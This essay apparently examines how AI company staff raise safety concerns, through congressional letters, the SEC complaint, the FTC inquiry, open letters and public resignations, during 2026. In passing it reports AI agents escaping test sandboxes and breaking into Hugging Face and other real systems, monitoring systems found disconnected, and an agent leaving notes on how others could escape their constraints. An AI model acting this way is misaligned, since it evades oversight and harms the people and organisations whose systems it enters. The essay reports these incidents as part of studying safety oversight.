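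The hearing may have had a slower effect on the senators who ran it, Richard Blumenthal, the Democratic chair, and Josh Hawley, the senior Republican. Both wrote to OpenAI on 9 September 2026. The letter from Blumenthal's office (2026) cited reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of its rogue agents and that its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to audit. Hawley, who by then chaired a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an inquiry, asking 16 questions and demanding documents by 1 October, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). He called OpenAI "reckless" for continuing to test after it had detected rogue behaviour. Both men might have written without the hearing, given how much news the breach made, but they already knew what insiders had been alleging.

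Insiders can also take their concerns to state and local legislatures. People who had recently left AI companies appeared before the New York City Council in October 2026. A city council can arrange a hearing quickly and attract reporters, but it has very little say over how a company in San Francisco trains a model.

### The complaint about OpenAI's agreements

The complaint that OpenAI insiders sent to the SEC in 2024 relied on Rule 21F-17, which dates from 2011. The rule forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating directly with the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC can act on an agreement's restrictive wording without showing that the company silenced anybody. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid $225,000 to settle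 charges that its separation agreements made departing employees give up whistleblower awards.

In a July 2024 letter to the SEC, OpenAI insiders similarly alleged that the company had required staff to waive their federal right to whistleblower compensation, according to a Reuters report relayed in Finansavisen's *Varsku fra AI-ansatte* (2024). They asked the commissioners to investigate the old non-disclosure agreements and to check whether OpenAI's changes met the SEC's rules. The complaint also covered the company's severance and employee agreements, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024).

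This was a clever choice of law, because the insiders needed only the contracts as evidence and did not have to prove that any model was dangerous. But even a complete victory would have protected people who wanted to talk to the SEC without requiring anyone to look at the models.

No outcome has become public. The SEC would neither confirm nor deny receiving a complaint. OpenAI told the press that its policy protected the right to raise issues with any government agency. By the company's account, it had dropped its non-disparagement terms before the July letter, so the complaint did not cause that change. The complaint may have contributed to the whistleblowing policy that OpenAI published in October.

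Grassley's office passed the insiders' letter to Reuters, and his staff contacted OpenAI twice in July to ask for its employment agreements. OpenAI had not supplied them by 1 August, when Grassley wrote to Altman. Five other senators had already written on 22 July to ask how OpenAI was meeting its safety commitments. Whistleblower Network News links the five senators' letter to the complaint and to employees' warnings about rushed testing.

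Much of the insiders' evidence reached Congress through newspapers. Grassley (2024) cited a *Washington Post* article in which employees said OpenAI had "squeezed" its safety testing before launching GPT-4o. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In a letter to Altman, Massachusetts Democrats Warren and Trahan cited a *New York Times* report on insiders who warned of a "reckless" race and a Reuters report on researchers who had written to the board. Congressional staff can use an article without knowing its sources, which protects the sources but makes it hard to ask them follow-up questions.

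### Greg Casar's letters

Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, has pursued OpenAI in writing since the Hugging Face breach.

| Date in 2026 | From | Contents | Answer due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 August | Casar and 28 other members | 23 questions and a request to publish the logs | 24 August |
| 31 August | OpenAI | A reply referring mostly to reports and presentations it or others had already made public | |
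| 2 September | Casar | Nine points still unanswered | 15 September |
| 29 October | Casar and 19 other Democrats | 11 sets of questions, mainly about the dismissed researchers and safety | 13 November |

The August letter, published by Rep. Casar's office (2026), is technically well informed. It asks how often OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission, what safeguards its Preparedness Framework required before the test, and what rewards the agents were pursuing. Two questions draw on Reuters reports that OpenAI had found monitoring systems disconnected in earlier tests and that an agent had left notes on how others could escape its constraints. Question 6 asks whether anyone inside or outside OpenAI had warned the company of such an incident.

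OpenAI replied a week late. In his follow-up, Casar (2026) called the response insufficient and complained that six supervised days for "hand-picked investigators" did not amount to releasing the logs. OpenAI had acknowledged earlier incidents in May and June in a footnote, but had not counted or described them. It had neither confirmed nor denied the report about disconnected monitors. Casar had also written to Anthropic, which in his view failed to answer most of his questions fully (Rep. Casar's office, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026).

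His nine points did not include question 6. Until *The New York Times* reported the two employees' warnings about poor monitoring, Casar had no good way to tell an omission from an honest "no". An insider who knows what the company left out can probably help a legislator most by telling staff which answer to challenge, and may not have to hand over any confidential documents.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers prompted the October letter. When the news broke, Casar promised "a demand for transparency", according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. Constantin reports that the signatories asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups and oversight bodies. They wanted Altman to promise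 not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to keep OpenAI's most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place.

No public reply to this letter is known, although the deadline passed on 13 November. On 10 August, Casar and 18 other members had also asked the House speaker, Mike Johnson, to schedule public hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies, but they did not get them. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, got no response from Johnson's spokesman.

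The letters put OpenAI's answers and refusals on record, so a later investigator can see which questions the company avoided. But they have not led the company to release the logs or reinstate anyone, and there is no sign that they changed how it tests models.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The FTC has much stronger tools than a group of minority members. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported on 30 September that the agency had opened an investigation earlier in the year. On 14 October, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas and help the agency gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) described each demand as more than 50 pages long. The demands cover documents on security incidents and safeguards,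 as well as marketing materials and privacy policies.

Marketing materials matter to the FTC because its mandate includes protecting consumers from deception. A company may have deceived its customers if it advertised its models as safe while its own records showed otherwise, but a model breaking out of a test is not in itself a consumer protection violation. An employee could therefore help the FTC most with evidence that contradicts a public claim. Even then, the agency usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice. It normally obtains an order that forbids the conduct and can seek fines if the company violates it.

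On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) first reported. People at other AI companies received similar demands, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026), but the agency would not say whether OpenAI's executives were among them. As of 4 November the FTC had given no date for the testimony and had taken no formal action against Anthropic or OpenAI.

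The inquiry was already a business risk, though. On the day of the testimony demand, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, and it warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models. Executives who had discounted an engineer's objection might take it more seriously if the same problem could delay a sale of shares.

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, told Reuters in September that companies must answer for the harm their chatbots do, and that logs from the incidents showed systems following instructions, not acting on their own. His claim about the logs is hard to reconcile with METR's findings on the Hugging Face attack. If an employee reports a concern about losing control of models, the FTC could treat it as ordinary negligence. The agency might still issue a useful order, but probably one aimed at sandboxes and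 advertising claims.

The FTC is also closer to the White House than its legal status suggests. Trump dismissed both Democratic commissioners in 2025, and by December 2026 only two of the five seats were filled, both by Republicans, according to Boursorama's *La FTC s'intéresse à l'IA de Google dans les établissements scolaires*. Ferguson also helps lead the president's Super Intelligence Force. An insider who avoids national security officials because they answer to Trump may find that the FTC is not much more independent.

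The FTC's inquiry involves METR, and a person familiar with the investigation told Curi that demands to outside AI organisations would follow. A demand to METR could cover its notes of conversations with company employees. Someone who confided in an evaluator might welcome that or be horrified, so employees have reason to ask how an evaluator would respond to a subpoena before confiding in it.

### Lawsuits and proposed laws

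State governments have gone to court sooner than the FTC. Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October, alleging that ChatGPT harms minors. In mid-November California brought a case much closer to the insiders' concerns. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control" and, ITPro reported, accused OpenAI of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. Employees had been making the same complaint since at least 2024. They would be obvious witnesses at a trial, and a subpoena would give them a stronger defence against a claim that they had broken their confidentiality agreements.

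Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's admissions, rather than insiders, started most of this activity. But insiders' earlier warnings made it harder for OpenAI to present the breach as bad luck.

Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, wants Congress to require companies to report serious incidents during internal training and testing and to preserve the logs. *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow* (Carson 2026) also calls for guaranteed access for independent auditors, who would work with government examiners, and for binding standards for risky internal tests. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has asked for mandatory national rules too, including incident reporting and independent assessments. Congress had not passed any such law by early December 2026. Supporting regulation in general is easy, so the test of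 OpenAI's position will be which specific duties it accepts once there is a bill to amend.

After Axios reported in November that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic feared their unreleased models, Casar said the public deserved "to hear directly from these employees". Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to put off action until the following year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Their party takes control of both chambers on 3 January 2027 and will then have the power to subpoena. Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, have been collecting lawmakers' plans for using the subpoena power. Most of the entries from the last week of November concern Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the export of advanced chips to China, so insiders who want a hearing on AI safety will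 have to compete for the committees' time.

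## Open letters signed by AI company staff

Employees who doubt that a committee will call them can instead agree on a short open letter, collect colleagues' signatures and publish it. Signing takes a few minutes and doesn't require a lawyer or any confidential documents. By September 2026, letters had become so common that some AI workers joked they had lost count of how many they had signed, according to a New York Times report in The Irish Times.

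Two letters have mattered most. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which criticised their employers and demanded more freedom to speak. In July 2026, more than 1,100 people at AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help make a coordinated slowdown possible. Two of the biggest employers endorsed the 2026 letter.

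### How staff organise a letter

Typically, a few people draft the letter and privately show it to colleagues whose signatures would give it more influence. These colleagues ask for changes, so most of the bargaining over the wording is finished before the public sees the letter.

The organisers then have to check the signatures. For its open letters, the Future of Life Institute verifies email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has its vetting team review the names. Organisers of a staff letter also need to confirm where signatories work. A message from a work address is good evidence, but the employer may be able to read it, which is a problem if the letter criticises the employer.

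Someone has to verify anonymous signatories too, because otherwise one person could add many fake signatures. The signatories have to trust whoever does this to keep their names secret. Six of the 13 people who signed the 2024 letter were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any company to sign by name.

Staff were more willing to be named in 2026. In *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatories on launch day and counted 867 named and 267 anonymous. Some of the anonymous signatories may have distrusted their managers, and others may have only wanted to avoid online abuse. The organisers listed one OpenAI employee by his online pseudonym, roon, because they thought it was cooler, although he had signed with his real name.

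An employer's hostility does not always limit the number of signatures. In May 2026, Meta employees put up flyers in at least five US offices against a programme that collects data on how they use their computers and trains AI models on it. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reports that more than 1,600 signed a petition against the programme, though a worker organising a union at Meta in London would speak only anonymously for fear of reprisal. "Pacing the Frontier" had 62 signatories from Meta at launch. The comparison is rough because the petition concerned people across the company, but it suggests that staff will sign in large numbers without the company's approval if the problem affects them directly.

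What a letter can achieve depends on who it is addressed to. A chief executive can grant a request immediately, as Google's leaders more or less did in 2018 after staff campaigned against Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. Andrias reports in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too* that Google announced it would not renew the contract. In April 2026 more than 600 Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified military work. Lovely reports in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that Google made a deal with the Pentagon anyway, allowing "any lawful use" of its AI, and that six other companies also made deals. With so many rivals willing to do the work, a refusal would have lost Google the business without denying the Pentagon much.

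Some letters are aimed mainly at other employees, to show them where the signers stand. In early 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter calling for limits on military AI while their companies were reportedly negotiating to accept an arrangement that Anthropic had rejected. The signers accused officials of playing the companies off against each other and wrote that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*.

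It makes sense to address a letter to a government when no company could grant the request alone. In 1945, scientists similarly petitioned the US president about the atomic bomb.

### Why numbers protect the people who sign

A company can dismiss one troublesome researcher and cite poor performance, but it would struggle to do that to three hundred in the same week, because the reason would be obvious and the work would stop. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues that leading AI researchers are nearly irreplaceable and that firing dozens of them for a protest would make national news.

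US labour law also gives some protection to "concerted activity", which roughly means two or more employees acting together over their working conditions, even if they have no union. Safety team staffing, whistleblower protection and the automation of researchers' own jobs could plausibly count as working conditions. A request for international coordination has less to do with the workplace, so its signatories would have a weaker claim to protection.

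These protections are uneven. The 2026 signatories include a recruiter and a content producer as well as several chief scientists, and a company could replace a recruiter fairly easily. Signing with many colleagues also protects staff only against retaliation for the signature itself. Jasmine Wang signed "Pacing the Frontier" along with hundreds of OpenAI colleagues, but this did not stop the company from dismissing her about two months later. OpenAI gave other reasons, and since it had endorsed the letter, there is little reason to think her signature counted against her.

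### A Right to Warn

The 2024 signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have only weak obligations to tell governments and none to tell the public. They wrote that employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies. The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

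The signatories made four requests of AI companies. None of the companies has met all of them.

| Request | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Do not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish it by withholding vested equity | OpenAI says that it dropped such terms in 2024, but Meta has enforced a non-disparagement agreement |
| Give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation | Partly met. OpenAI and Anthropic accept anonymous reports, but these go to the company's own staff |
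| Support open criticism, including in public, as long as trade secrets are protected | Partly met. OpenAI staff criticise the company publicly, and Anthropic encourages employees to talk to METR, but the October dismissals have reportedly frightened people at OpenAI |
| Do not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed | No frontier developer is known to have agreed |

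An employer could object that the fourth request would let each employee decide which secrets to release. A sincere employee could still misjudge the danger, or publish something that helps a competitor or a hacker. The fourth request does not repeat the third's exception for trade secrets.

The signatories had partly answered this in the letter. They accepted that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should use it first. Going public would be a last resort, and a company could make it rare by building the channel described in the second request. An independent expert receiving a report could then judge whether publication was justified, so the employee would not have to decide alone.

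This is a reasonable answer, but it doesn't settle who decides whether the process is adequate or has failed. An employee may think it has failed when the board believes it has heard the concern and decided against it. In the leak about OpenAI's Astra model, for example, the source may well have thought the public ought to know, while OpenAI's chief scientist feared a race to copy the technique, and both could be right.

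Critics at the time complained that the insiders had little to report. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one specific allegation in the accompanying New York Times article. In it, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, said some employees believed that Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer acknowledged that the confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail. The signatories were in an awkward position, because they were asking for permission to share the evidence that would have made people take their letter seriously.

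### Pacing the Frontier

"Pacing the Frontier" came out on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The signatories warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to back international work on the technical and political means "needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

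Jason Wolfe, a signatory from OpenAI, wanted developers to be more open about what they train and how they use models internally, and governments to be able to verify that other countries were keeping an agreement. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts have suggested a deal like those on nuclear arms control.

The letter launched with 1,134 signatories and later reached 1,386. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Almost half of the launch signatories were from Anthropic. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces figures from the researcher Andrew Trask, who compared the signature numbers with LinkedIn's staff counts that evening and found that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. LinkedIn's counts are approximate and include people who do no research.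 The figures still show that most employees had not signed, though some may never have seen the letter.

The organisers had to write a cautious text to get this many people to agree. thezvi, who strongly supports the letter, identified some of the choices that made it easy to sign. The letter asks governments to prepare for a slowdown without saying that one should begin. It uses "pacing", a term Wang had coined at OpenAI, and avoids the words "pause" and "shutdown". It also doesn't say how bad the worst outcome might be.

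As a result, people with different views could sign. OpenAI's Leo Gao described a "deadly race" and said companies must coordinate to slow down in order to survive. Vie McCoy, also at OpenAI, wrote "I'm not in favor of stopping" and looked forward to a galaxy shared with artificial superintelligences. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent not to have a plan. McCoy and Ball probably would not have signed an explicit call to stop training, and Gao would not have signed a statement that everything was under control.

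Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the letter had given up too much. He pointed to the phrase "address emerging risks", which he suspected an ordinary reader would take to mean models that break out of tests, while many signatories privately meant the end of humanity. thezvi agreed that the wording was deliberately ambiguous but thought the compromise was worthwhile. Soares has a point about readers, because people who don't know the signatories cannot tell from the text alone how frightened they are.

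The ambiguity also made the letter easy to misreport. The headline of a CNN story on ABC11, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), went further than the letter, which asks only for the means to slow down later. A signatory who opposed an immediate slowdown might reasonably have felt misrepresented.

### When the employer agrees

The day after the letter, OpenAI's Sam Altman told reporters on Capitol Hill that the company had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. He added that he had already talked to White House officials about the need to slow development as models grow more capable. OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported the letter's aim, and Anthropic said its own research led to the same conclusion. On 4 June, almost eight weeks before the letter, Anthropic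 had called for a globally coordinated way to pause development.

"Pacing the Frontier" is hard to describe as dissent, since staff who dissent ask their employer for something it doesn't want to give. Staff and managers jointly asked a government to solve a problem that the companies said none of them could solve alone. The letter didn't commit the companies to anything, and they could cite its account of competitive pressure to explain why they weren't slowing down by themselves.

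The signatures still have value when a company supports the letter. Several hundred OpenAI researchers saying they are worried is much better evidence than Altman saying it for them. Staff at rival companies also learned how many of their counterparts agreed with them. And because the companies endorsed the letter publicly, employees can quote the endorsement when a later decision seems to contradict it.

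Anthropic's staff had an opportunity to do this in the autumn. Wiblin reports that the company had been quietly circulating a draft federal bill under which the government could halt a model's training only if the commerce secretary personally approved the case and took it to one particular court. A stop order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. A company can evidently support tools for slowing AI down while trying to keep tight limits on who may use them. Wiblin sympathised with Anthropic's wish to limit the powers of an administration hostile to it, but he thought the bill would make dangerous work nearly impossible to stop. He urged employees to object, and a staff letter against the bill would have meant openly disagreeing with their employer. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better, and Anthropic said it would rewrite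 the part that overrides state law.

A letter of protest can win an employer's approval without getting results. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* after their dismissal. They mentioned that 394 OpenAI employees had signed "Pacing the Frontier", and they asked the company to circulate their own letter widely among staff. OpenAI said it agreed with their letter, but this did not reassure Wang. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, she wrote that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why".

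### The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff

The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff is an attempt to give employees something more permanent than an open letter. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it in September 2026, two days after Jacob Coxon posted his resignation from Anthropic. The Irish Times reported that it had begun as an informal side project whose organisers wanted better safeguards and a way for employees to jointly "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin addressed people who were wondering whether to resign as Coxon had, and encouraged those who stayed to think about how to use their leverage.

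By November the Coalition was supporting interested employees and looking into other ways to organise, according to Astral Codex Ten. It is not a recognised union and does not bargain with companies for staff. There is no public membership figure, and no company is known to have changed a decision because of it.

The Astral Codex Ten essay, written after contact with organisers, describes what an organised group of AI company staff might attempt. The group could demand that the company admit outside evaluators by a fixed date, or object when managers dismiss someone on weak grounds. The boldest idea involves groups at two rival companies. If OpenAI's managers wanted to build a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor, because they feared that Anthropic would build one first, organised staff at both companies could agree to refuse the work. Neither company would then have to worry that the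 other would build one first.

Executives can't easily make that agreement themselves. People familiar with the matter told The New York Times that the companies feared antitrust trouble if they jointly agreed to slow down. The essay argues that deals between groups of workers get less scrutiny, but concedes that this one might be only borderline legal, particularly if it looked like a favour to the two chief executives. The workers' agreement also wouldn't stop Meta or a Chinese developer from building the same model.

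### What the letters changed

Several OpenAI reforms that sound like responses to Right to Warn came before it. The hotline was already running, and the company had said it was removing the harshest exit terms after the news site Vox reported on them. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI announced its Safety and Security Committee a week before the letter. The published letter therefore cannot have caused these changes, though some of its organisers may have been pressing for them privately.

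OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy four months after the letter. The letter, the insiders' complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the senators' questions that July may each have contributed, but the public evidence doesn't show which mattered most.

The letter's influence on legislation is more plausible. Senator Chuck Grassley's bill of May 2025 would fill the gap in whistleblower law that the signatories had complained about, by protecting employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass, and extended them to contractors. Sayidali and colleagues begin their case for these proposals with Kokotajlo and the letter, so advocates were still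 citing the letter two years later. But Grassley's office also had the insiders' complaint about OpenAI's contracts, which gave him a separate reason to act.

"Pacing the Frontier" is even harder to credit with a result. The government was already intervening in the release of new models when the signatories made their request. It had imposed export controls on Anthropic's models, and officials' concerns had led OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in restricted tiers, according to Fortune. Engadget's *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* doubted that an administration so hostile to international cooperation would respond, and said the signatories must have known this. The White House accord of September covered internal controls and auditors but not international tools for slowing development, and Congress had passed no legislation on such tools by early December.

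The companies changed their behaviour that summer and autumn, but other events explain the change at least as well. Altman said that the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training. In September he told staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Amodei published an essay calling for the same thing. Both the September remark and the essay came within days of Coxon's resignation.

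The letter's clearest effect was to spread Wang's word "pacing" well beyond OpenAI, which gave executives a way to discuss slowing down without sounding as if they wanted to stop. The letter may also have made speaking out feel more normal. Coxon signed at launch, as did Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, Julie Steele of OpenAI and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind, and all three of them made much blunter public statements under their own names in the week he resigned. Coxon himself pointed to incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, which had worried him more and more until, as he put it, "eventually it kind of snapped".

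## Resigning in public and talking to the press

An employee who resigns in public can say exactly what they think, whereas the organisers of a joint letter need wording that hundreds of colleagues can accept. An employee who talks to a reporter anonymously can be just as frank without giving up their job. In both cases, the audience may have little way of checking the claims.

### What readers can check

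When a departing employee gives an opinion under their own name, readers can find out what job the person did and for how long, whether they own shares in the company, and whether former colleagues agree. This information doesn't settle whether the opinion is right, and nobody in 2026 can confirm a prediction about 2029.

Readers can check an insider's claims more easily when the insider discloses specific facts under their own name. William Saunders, for example, told the Senate that OpenAI's access controls were weak, and his account would have been just as specific in a newspaper. OpenAI could deny it, an auditor could test it, and other engineers could say whether it matched their experience. But confidentiality agreements exist to cover facts like these, so an insider who discloses them publicly under their own name takes a bigger legal risk than one who only gives an opinion.

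A reporter who uses anonymous sources knows who they are and can compare their accounts. Readers usually learn only how many sources there were, roughly how close they were to events, and how the company responded. They can't tell whether a source watched a test or heard about it secondhand, or whether the source has a grudge. Anonymity can also fail. After details of OpenAI's Astra model reached the press, the company's investigators asked three employees to unlock their phones.

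### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, had worked for three years on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, when it learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. According to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*, he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, and switched to safety research a week before he quit. He announced his resignation in a series of posts on X on 8 September.

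Jacob Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence that improves itself, and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly." Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up* also quotes his best-known claim, that AI developers sincerely think their technology may wipe out humanity before the decade is over. He insisted that this was not a marketing stunt, and said that many executives and senior researchers spoke carefully to the press but voiced their fears in private.

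Other parts of the thread got less attention. The Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ translated most of it in *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*. Coxon thought many people at OpenAI had not really taken in the risks. People at Anthropic understood them well, he wrote, but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. He was optimistic about coordination, but thought preventing a global race might take costly steps, such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities. He urged researchers at AI companies to use the moment to demand different conditions.

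Most of this is forecast or moral judgement, and very little of it discloses a fact about either company. The main exception is the claim about what his colleagues believed, which they could confirm or deny under their own names. He also gave a date for at least one forecast, telling The Wall Street Journal that things could already be out of control by the end of 2027, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*.

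The day after he resigned, Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, as Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity*. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that "neither company is acting responsibly" unless he considered the race itself irresponsible, which seems to be roughly what he meant. He told Axios that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners, and Reporter.gr adds that he considered Anthropic's safety work sincere. He had concluded that no company could responsibly build superhuman AI unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down. Someone who saw only the first post could easily have assumed that he had witnessed misconduct.

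Coxon rejects the word whistleblower, although supporters and critics both use it. He told Hindustan Times, in *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, that he wasn't revealing company secrets, only saying in public what AI researchers discuss in private. He might still be a whistleblower in the everyday sense, which includes people who warn of a danger, but he had no hidden wrongdoing to report.

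He also gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving after four months, because staff have to stay for six before any vest. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had criticised OpenAI at least as harshly. Giving up the Anthropic shares is decent evidence that he meant what he said, though not that he was right.

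### Colleagues who agreed with him

*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied within a day that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. He also wrote that the company's staff really do believe AI could kill all humans, and he put the chance of that happening within the next decade above 10%.

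Others joined in, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that the more senior ones are generally more concerned. Paul Christiano, former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, said recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown, according to The Free Press Journal.

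These replies support Coxon's claim about his colleagues well. Hubinger's is especially striking because he still worked at Anthropic and shared responsibility for the problem he said it had not solved. But the replies don't show how common the belief is, since people who thought the thread was overblown had less reason to post. The percentages are also personal judgements, and two well-informed people who gave figures as different as "more than 10" and "70" clearly didn't use the same method to reach them.

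### The two weeks after the post

The reaction was quick, and it split along lines that already existed.

- On 9 September the post had more than 115 million views.
- On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told a defence conference that it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop". People's fears, he said, had "coalesced in one well-written tweet". Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher’s AI Warning* (2026), a Bloomberg report, put the count at more than 150 million by then.
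- On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk also called for pacing. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued against a broad slowdown.
- President Trump dismissed the talk of risks to humanity as a "hoax" designed to help China, and said that a "strong and smart" president was the only guardrail the country needed.
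- Senator Bernie Sanders cited Coxon in a letter calling senators to a private briefing on the dangers of AI, according to RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026), a hostile account that is useful here only for such details.

By late September the view count had passed 170 million. X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, which means far fewer people will have read the thread, and fewer still will have reached the part about coordination.

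Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed with him. Coxon had said that a temporary ban on improving capabilities might be necessary. Amodei wrote in his essay that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", but that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", in passages quoted by Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026). He accepted much of Coxon's diagnosis but proposed a milder remedy, which a company can do fairly easily when the critic has not asked for anything more specific. Hubinger endorsed the essay the same day and wrote that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe.

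Huang told reporters he admired Coxon's courage, but he called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. Michael thought the free market, cooperation within the industry and engagement with government could reduce the harms. In their reported remarks, neither Michael nor Trump offered evidence that the models were easier to control than Coxon feared. Michael was scornful in public, but he discussed safety risks with an Anthropic executive five days later.

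### How much the resignation caused

The companies had taken most of their positions before the post. Anthropic's June proposal for a coordinated pause applied only if no competitor took advantage of it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up*. The same month, OpenAI suggested an international body that could slow development if necessary. The Hugging Face attack and "Pacing the Frontier" followed in July. Coxon wrote in the thread that warning shots such as the attack had made agreements between American labs more feasible. The week he resigned, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests.

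Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR and later wrote on X that "we may not survive this". His message was nearly the same as that of Coxon, a former maths olympiad teammate, but it drew far less attention.

In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned, partly to write poetry, and warned that the world was in danger. An OpenAI researcher resigned over ethical concerns the same week. Meanwhile, a post by the entrepreneur Matt Shumer comparing the moment to the eve of the pandemic drew 56 million views in 36 hours, according to Axios. Officials and legislators in Washington showed little interest despite the post's huge audience. By September, AI agents had broken into another company and more than a thousand AI workers had signed a letter, which made a frightening statement from an insider much easier to believe.

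The incidents probably did more than the resignation to change what executives and legislators were willing to say. Coxon's post seems to have affected when they spoke, and it gave people who were already uneasy a short text to react to. Amodei may have published sooner because of it, but no public evidence shows when he started writing. The traceable effects are narrower and include the Sanders letter and Michael's speech.

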